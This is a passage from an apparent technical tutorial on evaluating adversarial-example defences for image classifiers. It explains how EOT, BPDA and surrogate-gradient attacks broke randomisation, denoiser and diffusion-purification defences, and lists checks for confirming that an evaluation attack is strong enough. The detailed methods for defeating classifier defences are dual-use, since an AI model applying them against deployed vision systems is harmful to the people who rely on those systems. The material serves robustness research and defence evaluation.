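If one entry of the gradient has mean $g$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the random draws, the standard error of its estimate is $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. PGD uses only the sign. Suppose $\sigma$ is five times the size of $g$ and the noise is roughly normal:

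| Draws per step | Chance of the right sign | Effect of one step on a linear model, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 16% |
| 10 | 74% | 47% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% |

One draw per step can still work, despite its poor result in this table, because errors also cancel from step to step. Suppose $\epsilon = 2$ and each step moves a pixel value by 0.1 of a level. With one draw per step, the value moves in the right direction by an average of about 0.016 of a level per step, so it takes about 126 steps to move 2 levels. It then fluctuates near the 2-level limit, on average about a quarter of a level short. On a linear model this gives 87% of the full effect, with far less computation than 100 draws at every step.

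Swapping the gradient and the average can fail if the transformation has jumps. Suppose a defence changes a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 to 1 with probability $x$, and to 0 otherwise. The average output is $x$, which has a slope of 1. But each draw gives a step function with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the average of the slopes is zero. With BPDA, the attacker can use the identity for the backward pass, so every draw has a slope of 1, which matches the slope of the average output. This is why attacks on total variation minimisation and quilting needed both BPDA and averaging over draws.

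Sangxia Huang's entry in the NIPS 2017 competition, which came second in both attack tracks, had already used much the same idea. It averaged the gradient over several networks, and the non-targeted version also averaged it over random distortions of the image. Huang left the distortions out of the targeted version because they mostly led to wrong labels other than the chosen one.

### The two breaks

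Uesato and colleagues first repeated the 21-pattern test on 1,000 random images at $\epsilon = 2$ and measured 36% accuracy. They then ran a non-targeted attack on the average margin loss, with one new random draw for each gradient step, and accuracy fell to about 1% (1% in their text, less than 1% in their table). The 21-pattern attack was therefore weak enough to overstate robustness by at least 35 points.

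In their obfuscated gradients paper, Athalye and colleagues used EOT with random target classes at $\epsilon = 0.031$, or about 8 levels. The attack made the classifier assign every image to its target class and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten draws. They compare this with Xie's 32.8% accuracy, which was measured under a larger budget of 10 levels.

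Both teams attacked the random layers without the adversarially trained network that Xie's team had combined them with for the competition. Xie and colleagues reported 86.1% accuracy for the combination under C&W on the 21 patterns, but this figure is not very reliable. Without the random layers, the one-step attack left the same network with 84.4% accuracy at $\epsilon = 2$ and 90.2% at $\epsilon = 10$. True robust accuracy can't rise with $\epsilon$, because a larger $\epsilon$ allows every change that a smaller one does, so the one-step attack must have missed many errors at $\epsilon = 10$.

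### How to score a random classifier

A randomised classifier can be right about an attacked image on one draw and wrong on the next. Let $q$ be the probability that it is right. The measured accuracy then depends on the scoring rule:

| $q$ | One draw | Majority of 11 draws | Right at least once in 10 | Right all 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 1% | 89% | 0% |
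| 60% | 60% | 75% | 100% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 35% |

(The majority column counts an image as right if at least six of the 11 draws are right.)

Scoring on one draw is fair when the system answers once and the attacker gets one try. If the attacker can send the same image repeatedly and needs only one mistake, the last column is a more accurate measure, and a classifier that is right 90% of the time gives very little protection.

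Athalye and colleagues used the rule in the fourth column, which is the most generous to the defence. They also applied it to a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. EOT with ten draws per step reduced that defence's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.031$ under their ordinary scoring, but under the ten-out-of-ten rule they could claim only "below 10%". The 0.0% for random resizing is therefore a very strong result, because it means that all 10,000 draws across 1,000 images were misclassified.

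A majority vote suits a defence that itself votes before answering. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) instead averages the class probabilities over many random draws, and finds that this works better than voting. With enough draws, either method gives practically the same answer each time it runs on the same image. This steadies the defender's predictions but removes the unpredictability that was supposed to stop the attacker, who can now attack the average with EOT.

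### Barrage of Random Transforms

A defender can add more randomness if a few thousand patterns are too few. In 2019 Raff and colleagues proposed Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes BaRT as picking a random set of transformations for each image and applying them in random order, each with random settings. The transformations come from ten groups, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming and colour changes. Raff's team tested BaRT on ImageNet with attacks that included a combination of EOT and BPDA, and claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

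Sitawarin and colleagues suspected that the problem was BPDA. BaRT's inventors had trained a small network to imitate each transformation and used its gradient in the attack, even for transformations that were already differentiable. The inventors helped Sitawarin's team with the details but couldn't release their code or model, so the team built its own version of BaRT and tested it on Imagenette. The attack used 40 steps of PGD with EOT at $\epsilon = 16$.

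| Gradient used in the attack | Accuracy of BaRT |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% |
| Trained imitations for most transformations | 52.3% |
| The identity for every transformation | 36.5% |
| The exact gradient where there is one, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% |

Attacking through trained imitations of the transformations worked less well than treating the transformations as if they did nothing. Räber and colleagues found the opposite for JPEG alone. The difference probably lies in what the imitations had to learn. JPEG changes each small block separately. Cropping can move a pixel right across the image, but each output pixel in Raff's imitation networks depends only on input pixels less than 11 places away. BaRT also chains several transformations, so one bad imitation can ruin the gradient for the whole chain.

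Random guessing among Imagenette's ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so 25.2% would still be a modest success at such a large perturbation budget. To find out whether a better design could do more, Sitawarin and colleagues built their own version from 33 differentiable transformations and used an automatic search to tune how often and how strongly each was applied.

| Attack on the tuned defence | Imagenette, ε = 16 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 |
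|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Ordinary PGD with EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Their improved attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

Ordinary expectation over transformation (EOT) would have overestimated the defence's robustness by 64 points on Imagenette. The improved attack also averages over random draws, but it uses a different loss and optimiser. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute its success to lower variance in the gradients. More transformations make the gradients noisier, so a tester who only adds EOT to an existing attack may be measuring the effect of that noise rather than the defence's robustness. AutoAttack, the standard package for testing ordinary models, was the least effective attack on both datasets.

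They also tried training the defended network on attacked images. In the paper's abstract they call the resulting gain large, but in the introduction they say the combination was ineffective because even their attack was too weak to produce good training examples. They add that on CIFAR-10, where the results looked better, the combination still did worse than adversarial training without randomness.

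### What randomness costs and whether it helps

Random resizing lowers accuracy only slightly on ordinary photographs. With the random layers added, Xie's four networks still correctly classified 97.3% to 99.3% of the images that all four had classified correctly without them. The true loss may be smaller, because this test can't count images that are classified correctly only with the random layers. BaRT seems to lower accuracy more. It scored 88.1% on Imagenette, compared with 99.9% for the vision transformer that Räber and colleagues tested on lightly JPEG-compressed images, though the networks differ.

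Randomisation also slows classification. The competition entry, which used 30 draws per image, took a median of 126 seconds per batch of 100 images, compared with 17 seconds for the same network alone.

Randomising the image gives the defender very little protection against an attacker who knows the defence. In 2022, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that most such defences have too little randomness to withstand even ordinary PGD, without EOT. This fits the result of Uesato and colleagues, because PGD on a randomised model gets a new random draw at each step, which amounts to EOT with $k = 1$.

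In the slides for the work, Gao describes a trade-off between robustness and invariance. To stay accurate, a classifier has to give the same answer however the defence transforms the image. But if $f(t(x)) = f(x)$ held for every transformation and every image, including attacked ones, the random layers would have no effect, and any attack on the undefended network would work just as well on the defended one. The defence can help only where the transformations change the classifier's answers, and accuracy suffers if they also change its answers on ordinary photographs.

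More varied transformations can still make an attack harder. In their work on printed objects, Athalye and colleagues found that a wider distribution of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, so a wide enough distribution might protect some images at a fixed budget. But the tuned defence of Sitawarin and colleagues, which used 33 kinds of transformation, had below-chance accuracy at $\epsilon = 16$, and they didn't report results for a budget as small as 2.

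Randomness is more useful against attackers who can't see the model. In the slides, Gao calls these defences "not promising" overall but accepts that they still make black-box attacks harder, which the competition results support. This advantage may shrink, because attackers can randomise too. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) applies a random transformation to the image at every step of an attack, and reports that the resulting adversarial examples fool unfamiliar ImageNet networks much more often.

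## Attacking denoisers and generative purifiers

A defender can train a neural network to undo the attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier, instead of using a fixed procedure such as JPEG compression or random resizing. The network is usually differentiable, so an attacker can in principle run PGD through it. This was easy with the denoisers of 2017, but it is error-prone and takes a lot of computation with the diffusion models that came later. Stronger attacks on these diffusion defences have repeatedly reduced accuracy below what defenders first reported.

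### The High-level Guided Denoiser

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, describe the denoiser that won the NIPS 2017 competition. They first trained an ordinary denoising network $D$ to make the cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel. At $\epsilon = 4$ it removed about a fifth of the pixel noise, but accuracy on attacked images rose only from 14.5% to 20.0%. The remaining noise grew through the classifier's layers, and by the top layer it was nearly as large as without denoising.

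They therefore changed the training goal. With $x$ for the original image, $x^*$ for its attacked copy and $f_l$ for the classifier's output at layer $l$, the new denoiser minimises

$$\|f_l(D(x^*)) - f_l(x)\|_1 .$$

In the version Liao and colleagues preferred, $f_l$ gives the logits. The classifier, an Inception-v3, keeps its original weights, and the training needs no labels. They attacked each of 30,000 ImageNet photographs in seven ways, at perturbation sizes from 1 to 16. They computed the attacks in advance on three undefended networks, with at most eight steps.

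Their "white-box" test used 10,000 other photographs and two attacks:

| Defence | No attack | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Denoiser trained to match pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| Denoiser trained to match logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% |

The top row shows that the attacks were weak. An undefended network should have almost no accuracy at $\epsilon = 4$, and its accuracy should fall when the budget is quadrupled. One attack took a single step and the other took four. Both were also among the seven attacks Liao's team used to make the training images.

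The larger problem was that the attacker knew the classifier but not the denoiser. Liao and colleagues concede in a footnote that their white-box attacks "should be called oblivious attacks", Carlini and Wagner's term for attacks by someone who doesn't know that a defence exists.

Liao's team also noticed that the logit-matching denoiser's output was further from the original photograph, pixel by pixel, than the attacked image had been. They concluded that the denoiser works partly by adding changes that push the classifier back towards the right label. The classifier is still as sensitive to faint patterns as before, so an attacker who can influence what the denoiser adds may be able to push it towards a wrong label.

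### PGD through the denoiser and the classifier

Uesato and colleagues repeated the oblivious test at $\epsilon = 2$ and measured 75% accuracy. When they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, accuracy fell to 0%. The denoiser does no rounding, unlike JPEG, and uses no randomness, so standard software can compute the gradient of the whole system. The attacker doesn't need to approximate the gradient with BPDA or estimate it from queries with SPSA.

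A denoiser can stop every attack computed on the classifier alone and still fail. As a toy example, suppose an image has two pixel values, and a wrong class gains 3 on the true class for each unit added to the first value and 1 for each unit added to the second. The best attack on the classifier alone raises both values by $\epsilon$ and gains $4\epsilon$. A denoiser that subtracts the average of the two changes from each value reduces both changes to zero, so this attack gains nothing. But an attacker who differentiates through the denoiser raises the first value by $\epsilon$ and lowers the second by $\epsilon$. The average change is then zero, so the denoiser subtracts nothing and the attack gains $3\epsilon - \epsilon = 2\epsilon$. The label changes if the true class leads by less than $2\epsilon$.

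Liao and colleagues trained their denoiser only on attacks against undefended networks, so the training did nothing to prevent errors that appear only when the denoiser and classifier are combined. Adversarial training instead computes new attacks on the current network throughout training. Liao and colleagues mention generating attacks during training as future work.

The 75-point difference between the two tests therefore came entirely from the choice of network to differentiate. It was foreseeable because, as Uesato's team point out, Gu and Rigazio had reported the same effect on MNIST in 2014. Putting an autoencoder in front of a classifier helped against oblivious attackers, but an attacker who attacked the two together could fool them more easily than the classifier alone. Liao and colleagues cite that work as the first to use a denoising autoencoder as a defence.

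Uesato and colleagues count the denoiser as real progress against attackers who can't see the model. But the entry on it in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still makes the broader claim that the denoiser improves robustness against both white-box and black-box attacks.

### Pixel Deflection

Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, knew that attackers could differentiate through a smooth defence, so they built one without useful derivatives. It works in three stages:

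1. Compute a rough map of where the object is, using the classifier's five most likely classes so that a wrong top label does less damage.
2. Pick a pixel at random and replace it with a random neighbour from a small window, with a higher chance of doing so outside the object. Make 100 such attempts.
3. Split the image into coarse and fine patterns with a wavelet transform, shrink the amount of each pattern towards zero, and put the image back together.

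The 100 replacements change at most about 0.2% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image. They barely affect the classifier, but Prakash and colleagues expected them to disrupt an attacker's carefully arranged changes.

The tests used only images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly before the attack. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, the network still classified 4.8% of these correctly without the defence, 92.7% with it, and 98.0% when the defence took a majority vote over ten runs. Since the network classifies 76% of all images correctly without an attack, 98.0% corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 74%. Against an iterative version of Goodfellow's attack, the defence raised the share classified correctly from 14.1% to 83.7%.

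As with Liao's denoiser, none of these attacks took the defence into account. Prakash and colleagues first call them white-box, because the attacker sees the classifier's weights, but in a later table caption they call them black-box, because the attacker doesn't know about the defence. They left out PGD, saying it doesn't scale well to large images, although it differs from the iterative attack they used mainly in its random starting point.

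Both defences were due to appear at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2018. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, took the code and trained models that the inventors had released and attacked them at $\epsilon = 4$, using cross-entropy loss:

| Defence | Attack | Accuracy left | Success with a random target |
|---|---|---|---|
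| Pixel Deflection | PGD, with BPDA for the pixel replacement | 0% | 97% |
| High-level Guided Denoiser | PGD, unmodified | 0% | 100% |

Pixel Deflection is random, so they counted a targeted attack as successful only if the classifier gave the target label nine times out of ten. They don't state how many images they used, but the number hardly matters when the results are this close to 0% and 100%.

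The denoiser's 0% accuracy at $\epsilon = 4$ adds little to Uesato's 0% at $\epsilon = 2$, except that every targeted attack at $\epsilon = 4$ succeeded. Athalye and Carlini give no figure for Pixel Deflection at $\epsilon = 2$. In Brendel's tests on an undefended ResNet-50, though, targeted attacks needed about 3.3 times as large a perturbation as non-targeted ones. Since 97% of targeted attacks succeed against Pixel Deflection at $\epsilon = 4$, it is unlikely to stop many non-targeted attacks at $\epsilon = 2$.

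Athalye and Carlini also object to using oblivious attacks as evidence for a defence. Carlini and Wagner defined this very weak attacker, who is unaware of the defence, to show that some defences fail even against it. Many earlier defences already resist such an attacker, and a serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Athalye and Carlini argue that even in the black-box setting, the attacker may know which defence is running and lack only its exact parameters.

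### PixelDefend

Unlike Liao's denoiser, which learned from examples of attacks, a generative purifier learns only what ordinary images look like. An early example is PixelDefend, which Song and colleagues proposed in 2017. It uses a PixelCNN, a network that assigns a probability to any image. Song's team argued that attacked images mostly have low probability, so PixelDefend changes the pixels, by up to 16 levels in its best version, to make the image more probable before it is classified.

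On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8$, Uesato and colleagues measured 75% accuracy for PixelDefend under a one-step transfer attack. PGD did little better, because the gradient faded over PixelDefend's many small adjustments. SPSA, which needs no gradient, reduced accuracy to 10%. They tested their own faster version of PixelDefend, so the figures for the original may differ somewhat, and they suspected that a longer attack would find more errors.

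They also tested the assumption that adversarial images have low probability by using a PixelCNN as a detector. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 99.7% of images from an ordinary PGD attack. When the attack raised the image's probability while lowering the classifier's margin, the detector caught none. These images fooled the classifier, and the PixelCNN gave them higher probability than the original photographs.

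### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a purifier called DiffPure. It works like this:

1. Shrink the attacked image $x_a$ slightly and add Gaussian noise $\eta$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\eta .$$

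2. Run the diffusion model backwards from time $t^*$ to time 0. Each small step removes some noise and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The noising process runs from $t = 0$, the untouched image, to $t = 1$, pure noise. On ImageNet, Nie and colleagues stopped at $t^* = 0.15$ and then denoised in steps of 0.001, so purifying one image takes 150 runs of a large network. The value of $t^*$ has to be large enough to remove the attack but small enough to preserve the object. DiffPure appeals to defenders because it works with any existing classifier, and neither the classifier nor the diffusion model has been trained on a particular kind of attack.

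Nie's team proved that the distribution of attacked images moves steadily closer to that of clean images as noise is added. The theorem doesn't show that the attack has disappeared by $t^* = 0.15$, and a rough calculation suggests that it hasn't. With a common noise schedule, $\alpha$ is about 0.79 at that point. On the 0–255 scale, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 59 levels, while a perturbation of 4 levels has shrunk to about 3.5. That is too small to detect in a single pixel value, but the diffusion model works on 256 by 256 images with 196,608 values, and the attacker can shift all of them together. If each value's change is multiplied by $+1$ or $-1$ to match the direction in which the attacker pushed it, and the results are added up, the attack contributes about $3.5n$ to the total and the noise has a standard deviation of about $59\sqrt{n}$. With $n = 196{,}608$, the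 attack stands out by some 27 standard deviations.

Anyone who knows the attack pattern can therefore still easily detect it in the noised image. The defence works only if the diffusion model fails to restore the pattern, or restores it in a form that no longer fools the classifier. A tester has to attack the diffusion model and classifier together to find out whether the defence works.

Nie and colleagues did attack the whole system. They ran AutoAttack with EOT on 512 ImageNet images at $\epsilon = 4$, averaging 20 random draws per gradient. They used AutoAttack's versions for ordinary and randomised models and reported the lower of the two accuracies.

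| Classifier behind DiffPure | No attack | AutoAttack, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 40.9% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 71.2% | 44.4% |
| DeiT-S, a vision transformer | 73.6% | 43.2% |

This was a far more serious test than Liao's or Prakash's. With 512 images, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, which is small compared with the distance from zero, but the gradient is doubtful.

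### Why the gradient is hard to get

Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every layer, so 150 runs of the diffusion model need about 150 times the memory of one. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit only 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes of memory, even with the small images of CIFAR-10.

The length of the chain also distorts the gradient. *DiffAttack* (2023), which proposes an attack for these purifiers, lists vanishing and exploding gradients among the obstacles, along with memory and randomness. Over 150 steps, multiplying the gradient by 0.97 at each step would shrink it to about 1% of its original size, while multiplying by 1.03 would grow it 84-fold. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so scaling the whole gradient evenly would do no harm. But if it shrinks in some directions and grows in others, one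 direction can become 8,000 times larger than another, and small numerical errors in the large one can swamp the small one.

Finally, the defence draws fresh noise at every step, so two runs on the same image give different results and different gradients. An attacker who averages gradients over 20 draws at each of 100 attack steps must run the purifier 2,000 times per image. That takes 300,000 runs of the diffusion model, not counting the backward passes.

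Nie's team got around the memory problem with the adjoint method. It recomputes the intermediate images instead of storing them, working back from the purified image by solving a second equation that also yields the gradient. Memory use therefore stays constant regardless of the number of steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but the numerical solver makes small errors at each step. Nie and colleagues checked that steps ten times finer hardly changed the measured accuracy. The check was sensible, but it compares one adjoint gradient with another, so it can't show what a different method would have found.

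### The re-evaluations

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker builds a shortened purifier that fits into memory and computes its gradient by ordinary backpropagation. This gradient only approximates that of the full purifier, but it avoids the adjoint solver's errors.

They ran 200 steps of PGD with 20 draws per step on 512 CIFAR-10 images at $\epsilon = 8$, and averaged the accuracy over five runs. For DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, they report:

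| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | 81.5% |
| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradient | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack | 63.6% |
| PGD with EOT, surrogate gradient | 46.8% |

Changing only how the gradient was computed lowered accuracy by 27.5 points. BPDA was the weakest attack here, although it had broken learned compression when PGD through the codec failed. DiffPure alters the image much more than a codec does, so an approximation that ignores the alteration probably gives inaccurate gradients. A tester can't know in advance which approximation will work and has to try several.

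The same attack did more damage to a purifier called GDMP, which pulls the cleaned image towards the input so as not to lose detail. Its accuracy fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%. Lee and Kim then compared GDMP with two variants, one without this guidance and one that uses SSIM, a measure of visual similarity:

| Version of GDMP | No attack | BPDA | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
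| Guidance by squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Guidance by SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

The three versions look equally robust under BPDA, so a designer would pick the SSIM version for its higher accuracy on clean images. But that version is by far the least robust under the stronger attack. This makes sense because pulling the output towards an attacked image helps preserve the adversarial perturbation.

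Lee and Kim's results also cast doubt on the value of the fresh noise. Nie's team had found that DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random backward steps but only 39.9% with deterministic ones, and considered the randomness an important source of robustness. Under Lee and Kim's attack at the same noise level, the random sampler kept 44.8% and the DDIM sampler, which normally adds no fresh noise, kept 37.2%. At twice the noise level, DDIM was slightly ahead. The setups aren't identical, but most of the original 31-point advantage probably arose because the random version was harder to attack effectively.

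With a larger classifier on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues measured 71.3% accuracy for DiffPure, and Lee and Kim measured 51.1%. *ADBM* (2024) built on both of their attacks and lowered the accuracy to 45.8%.

On ImageNet the reduction was much smaller. At $\epsilon = 4$, Lee and Kim measured 38.7% accuracy under attack for DiffPure with ResNet-50, compared with Nie's 40.9%. Without an attack, they measured 71.5%, compared with Nie's 67.8%. As a share of accuracy without an attack, accuracy under attack fell from 60% in Nie's evaluation to 54% in Lee and Kim's.

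Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure with 200 steps on CIFAR-10 but only 20 on ImageNet, presumably because of the compute required, although the ImageNet images have 64 times as many pixels. Their results therefore don't show that DiffPure is sounder on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The 38.7% is an upper limit from a short attack with an approximate gradient, and they don't report how much lower it would have been with a longer attack.

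### The defenders' replies

Lee and Kim also proposed a defence that purifies the image eight times in a row, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last, and combines the predictions from ten such runs. On ImageNet at $\epsilon = 4$ it kept 42.2% accuracy under their 20-step attack, 3.4 points more than DiffPure.

That gain is hard to trust. In their experiments with repeated purification on CIFAR-10, the best attack on five rounds computed its gradient through only three, and the best attack on three rounds computed it through only two. A correct gradient through all the rounds should work at least as well as one through some of them, so the longer gradients had probably deteriorated, as in the tests of repeated JPEG compression by Räber's team. Lee and Kim's defence is also extremely slow. On ImageNet, the eight rounds take 620 denoising steps, and classifying one photograph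 takes ten runs, or 6,200 steps.

They add that on CIFAR-10 their defence keeps over 80% accuracy against four other attacks, including 89.4% against the black-box Square attack. But their PGD attack had already reduced the same defence to 55.8% at the same budget, so the higher figures show only that the other attacks are weaker.

Other replies adopted Lee and Kim's PGD attack as the standard test, which is better than relying on BPDA or AutoAttack alone. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) uses it on ImageNet at $\epsilon = 4$ and on CIFAR-10, where it claims the best robustness of any purifier. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024), which introduces the purifier DiffAP, also calls PGD with EOT the hard case, but it averages only five draws per step where Lee and Kim used 20, which doubles the random error in each gradient.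 A defence based on a new way of random sampling needs more draws, if anything, and the paper's additional "asynchronous" attack doesn't settle whether five are enough.

### How much robustness is left

DiffPure's accuracy under attack hasn't collapsed as the High-level Guided Denoiser's did. Three teams have attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 using gradients through some version of the purifier, and the lowest accuracy any of them reported for the larger classifier is 45.8%. The purifier probably adds real robustness and doesn't only spoil the attacker's gradients.

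One of Lee and Kim's experiments suggests that the real effect of purification is limited. They put the purifier in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, and its robust accuracy fell from 69.0% to 58.2%, or to 53.0% with twice as many noising steps. Nie and colleagues had reported that the same kind of combination improved robustness, but they had used AutoAttack with the adjoint gradient. A robust classifier should benefit from purification that removes most of an attack and keeps the object recognisable, but this one apparently lost more from the damage to the image than it gained from the cleaning.

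The published accuracies also apply only to an attacker who gets a single try. DiffPure classifies one random purification, so an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly would probably push accuracy on ImageNet below Lee and Kim's 38.7%. A majority vote over many purifications would protect images that DiffPure usually gets right, but each purification takes 150 network runs, so voting would multiply a running time that Nie and colleagues already considered too long for real-time use.

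## Checking that the attack was strong enough

A tester has to check the attack as well as the defence, because a model that keeps 40% accuracy under attack may be robust or may have faced a badly built attack. Nie and colleagues tested their complete diffusion purifier with a respected package of attacks, but an attack with a better gradient still lowered the accuracy they reported on CIFAR-10 by 20 points.

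### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that a properly working attack should not produce. A tester can look for them without knowing how robust the model is.

An iterative attack such as PGD should break at least as many images as a one-step attack, because it can make the same move and then improve on it. If it breaks fewer, this is a sign of a weak attack, which has probably stopped at a local peak of the loss. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after every step for a single image. The loss should rise at nearly every step, and if it jumps about, a smaller step size may help.

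A black-box attack shouldn't beat a white-box attack, because an attacker who knows the model could ignore that knowledge and run the black-box attack. Croce and Hein found a clear case of this failure in a CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues, which had 79.3% accuracy before any attack. A black-box attack cut accuracy to 20.4%, while the best of three gradient attacks cut it to 32.3% and the worst didn't lower it at all. When this happens, the tester should collect the images that the model misclassifies only under the black-box attack and work out why the gradient attacks failed on them. Often some part of the model rounds or randomises its input, which BPDA or EOT can handle.

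This sign can also appear on a robust model. On the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, the same black-box attack left 88.6% accuracy, while the best gradient attack left 90.6%. The gradient attack could clearly have been stronger, but the model was still robust, with 88.5% accuracy under all the attacks together.

An attack with no limit on $\epsilon$ should succeed on every image, since the attacker can replace the photograph with a picture of something else. If it doesn't, the attack has a fault, such as a zero gradient or code that still clips the image to the old limit. Plotting accuracy against $\epsilon$ until accuracy reaches zero shows where the attack stops making progress. The same reasoning can rule out some claims of robustness without running an attack. On MNIST, the median $\ell_2$ distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so no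 defence can raise the median distance to an adversarial example to 9 or more.

Random search should be much weaker than following the gradient. In a linear model with 150,528 inputs and equal weights, the best of 100,000 random patterns of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ shifts the output by only about 1.1% of the maximum. At $\epsilon = 2$, that is the same shift as an optimal attack at about 0.02 levels. If random search finds an error that PGD missed, PGD's gradient must be nearly useless on that image. The tester can check this by comparing the computed gradient with changes in the loss measured by querying the model. The guidelines recommend trying a few hundred thousand random samples on each of about 100 images, starting with large changes and moving to smaller ones after each success.

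A larger $\epsilon$ should help the attacker, because it allows every change that a smaller one does. If it doesn't help, a common reason is that the attack can't move pixel values far enough. Ten steps of 0.1 levels move a pixel value by at most one level, so raising $\epsilon$ from 2 to 8 gives the attack little beyond a wider random start. The number or size of the steps has to grow with $\epsilon$. A tester could also start the attack at $\epsilon = 8$ from the images found at $\epsilon = 2$, so that the success rate can't fall. But if the attack is still broken, this only hides the problem.

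### Why passing all five proves nothing

These checks compare different attacks, or the same attack at different budgets, so they can miss a weakness that all the attacks share. Croce and Hein's results include such a case, a CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang. PGD with cross-entropy left 59.1% accuracy, close to the 58.6% that Wang and Zhang had reported, and a black-box attack was weaker, as expected, leaving 64.2%. But a targeted attack with a different loss left 33.6%, and four attacks together left 29.4%. Using only the first two attacks would have overestimated the model's robustness by about 30 points.

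Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that their signs may not catch every case. Carlini and colleagues call their own, much longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that some useless defences would pass every item on it, and they point out that Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, doesn't satisfy them all. (Mądry's team did run all five of the checks above.)

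### The order of work

The tester first checks the number of steps, because it is the easiest thing to change, and doubles it until accuracy stops falling. According to the guidelines, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at $\epsilon = 8$ with a step size of 1 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though some defences have required a million. Stopping at 100 steps is hard to justify, since few attackers would have enough compute for 100 steps but not 1,000.

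A flat curve shows only that this attack has stopped improving. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on several robust models with seven different step sizes. The loss levelled off every time, but always below the value reached by their own version of PGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs.

The next step is to restart the attack from random points within the perturbation budget. According to the guidelines, using at least ten starting points is effective. If accuracy still falls with each restart, the test needs more restarts.

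Restarts don't help if the loss itself is at fault, so the tester should also try several losses. With $p_j$ for the probability of class $j$, the gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \ell_{\text{CE}} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\, \nabla_x z_j .$$

When the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by a little over 100, 32-bit arithmetic rounds $p_y$ to 1 and every other probability to 0, so the gradient becomes zero. Multiplying a network's logits by a large constant can cause this without changing its predicted labels or making it more robust.

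A CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues had 81.3% accuracy without an attack, and Croce and Hein's improved PGD with cross-entropy lowered it only to 79.7%. Other losses lowered it to about 41%. Cross-entropy also worked much better when Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant before computing the loss.

After that, the tester should aim the attack at several of the highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, and then run a gradient-free attack such as SPSA. SPSA needs the model's confidence scores. If the defence rounds or hides these, the tester can use a hard-label attack, which needs only the predicted label but takes many more queries.

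Gradient-free attacks do badly on randomised models, so their failure there is weak evidence of robustness. One randomised CIFAR-10 defence had 82.4% accuracy before the attack. Croce and Hein's black-box attack reduced this to 78.6%, while PGD with gradients averaged over 20 draws reduced it to 48.8%.

The last and most important step is an attack designed for the particular defence. Researchers tuned all the standard attacks on earlier defences, so they could easily fail on a new one. The tester has to consider how the new defence might be stopping them and change the attack accordingly.

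A new attack may be faulty, so it needs testing too. If the defence is random, the tester can fix the random draw and check that the attack succeeds. If the defence has a strength setting, the attack should succeed when the setting is low. The attack should also work on defences that others have already broken.

A reviewer needs the defence's code and the exact trained model to repeat these checks. When Athalye and colleagues attacked a group of defences in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them.

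### Taking the worst result for each image

Different attacks may succeed on different images. A real attacker could try all of them and keep whichever works, so an image should count as correctly classified only if the model is right under every attack. Suppose two attacks on 100 images give these results:

| Images | After attack A | After attack B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Right | Right | Right |
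| 15 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 15 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 45 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

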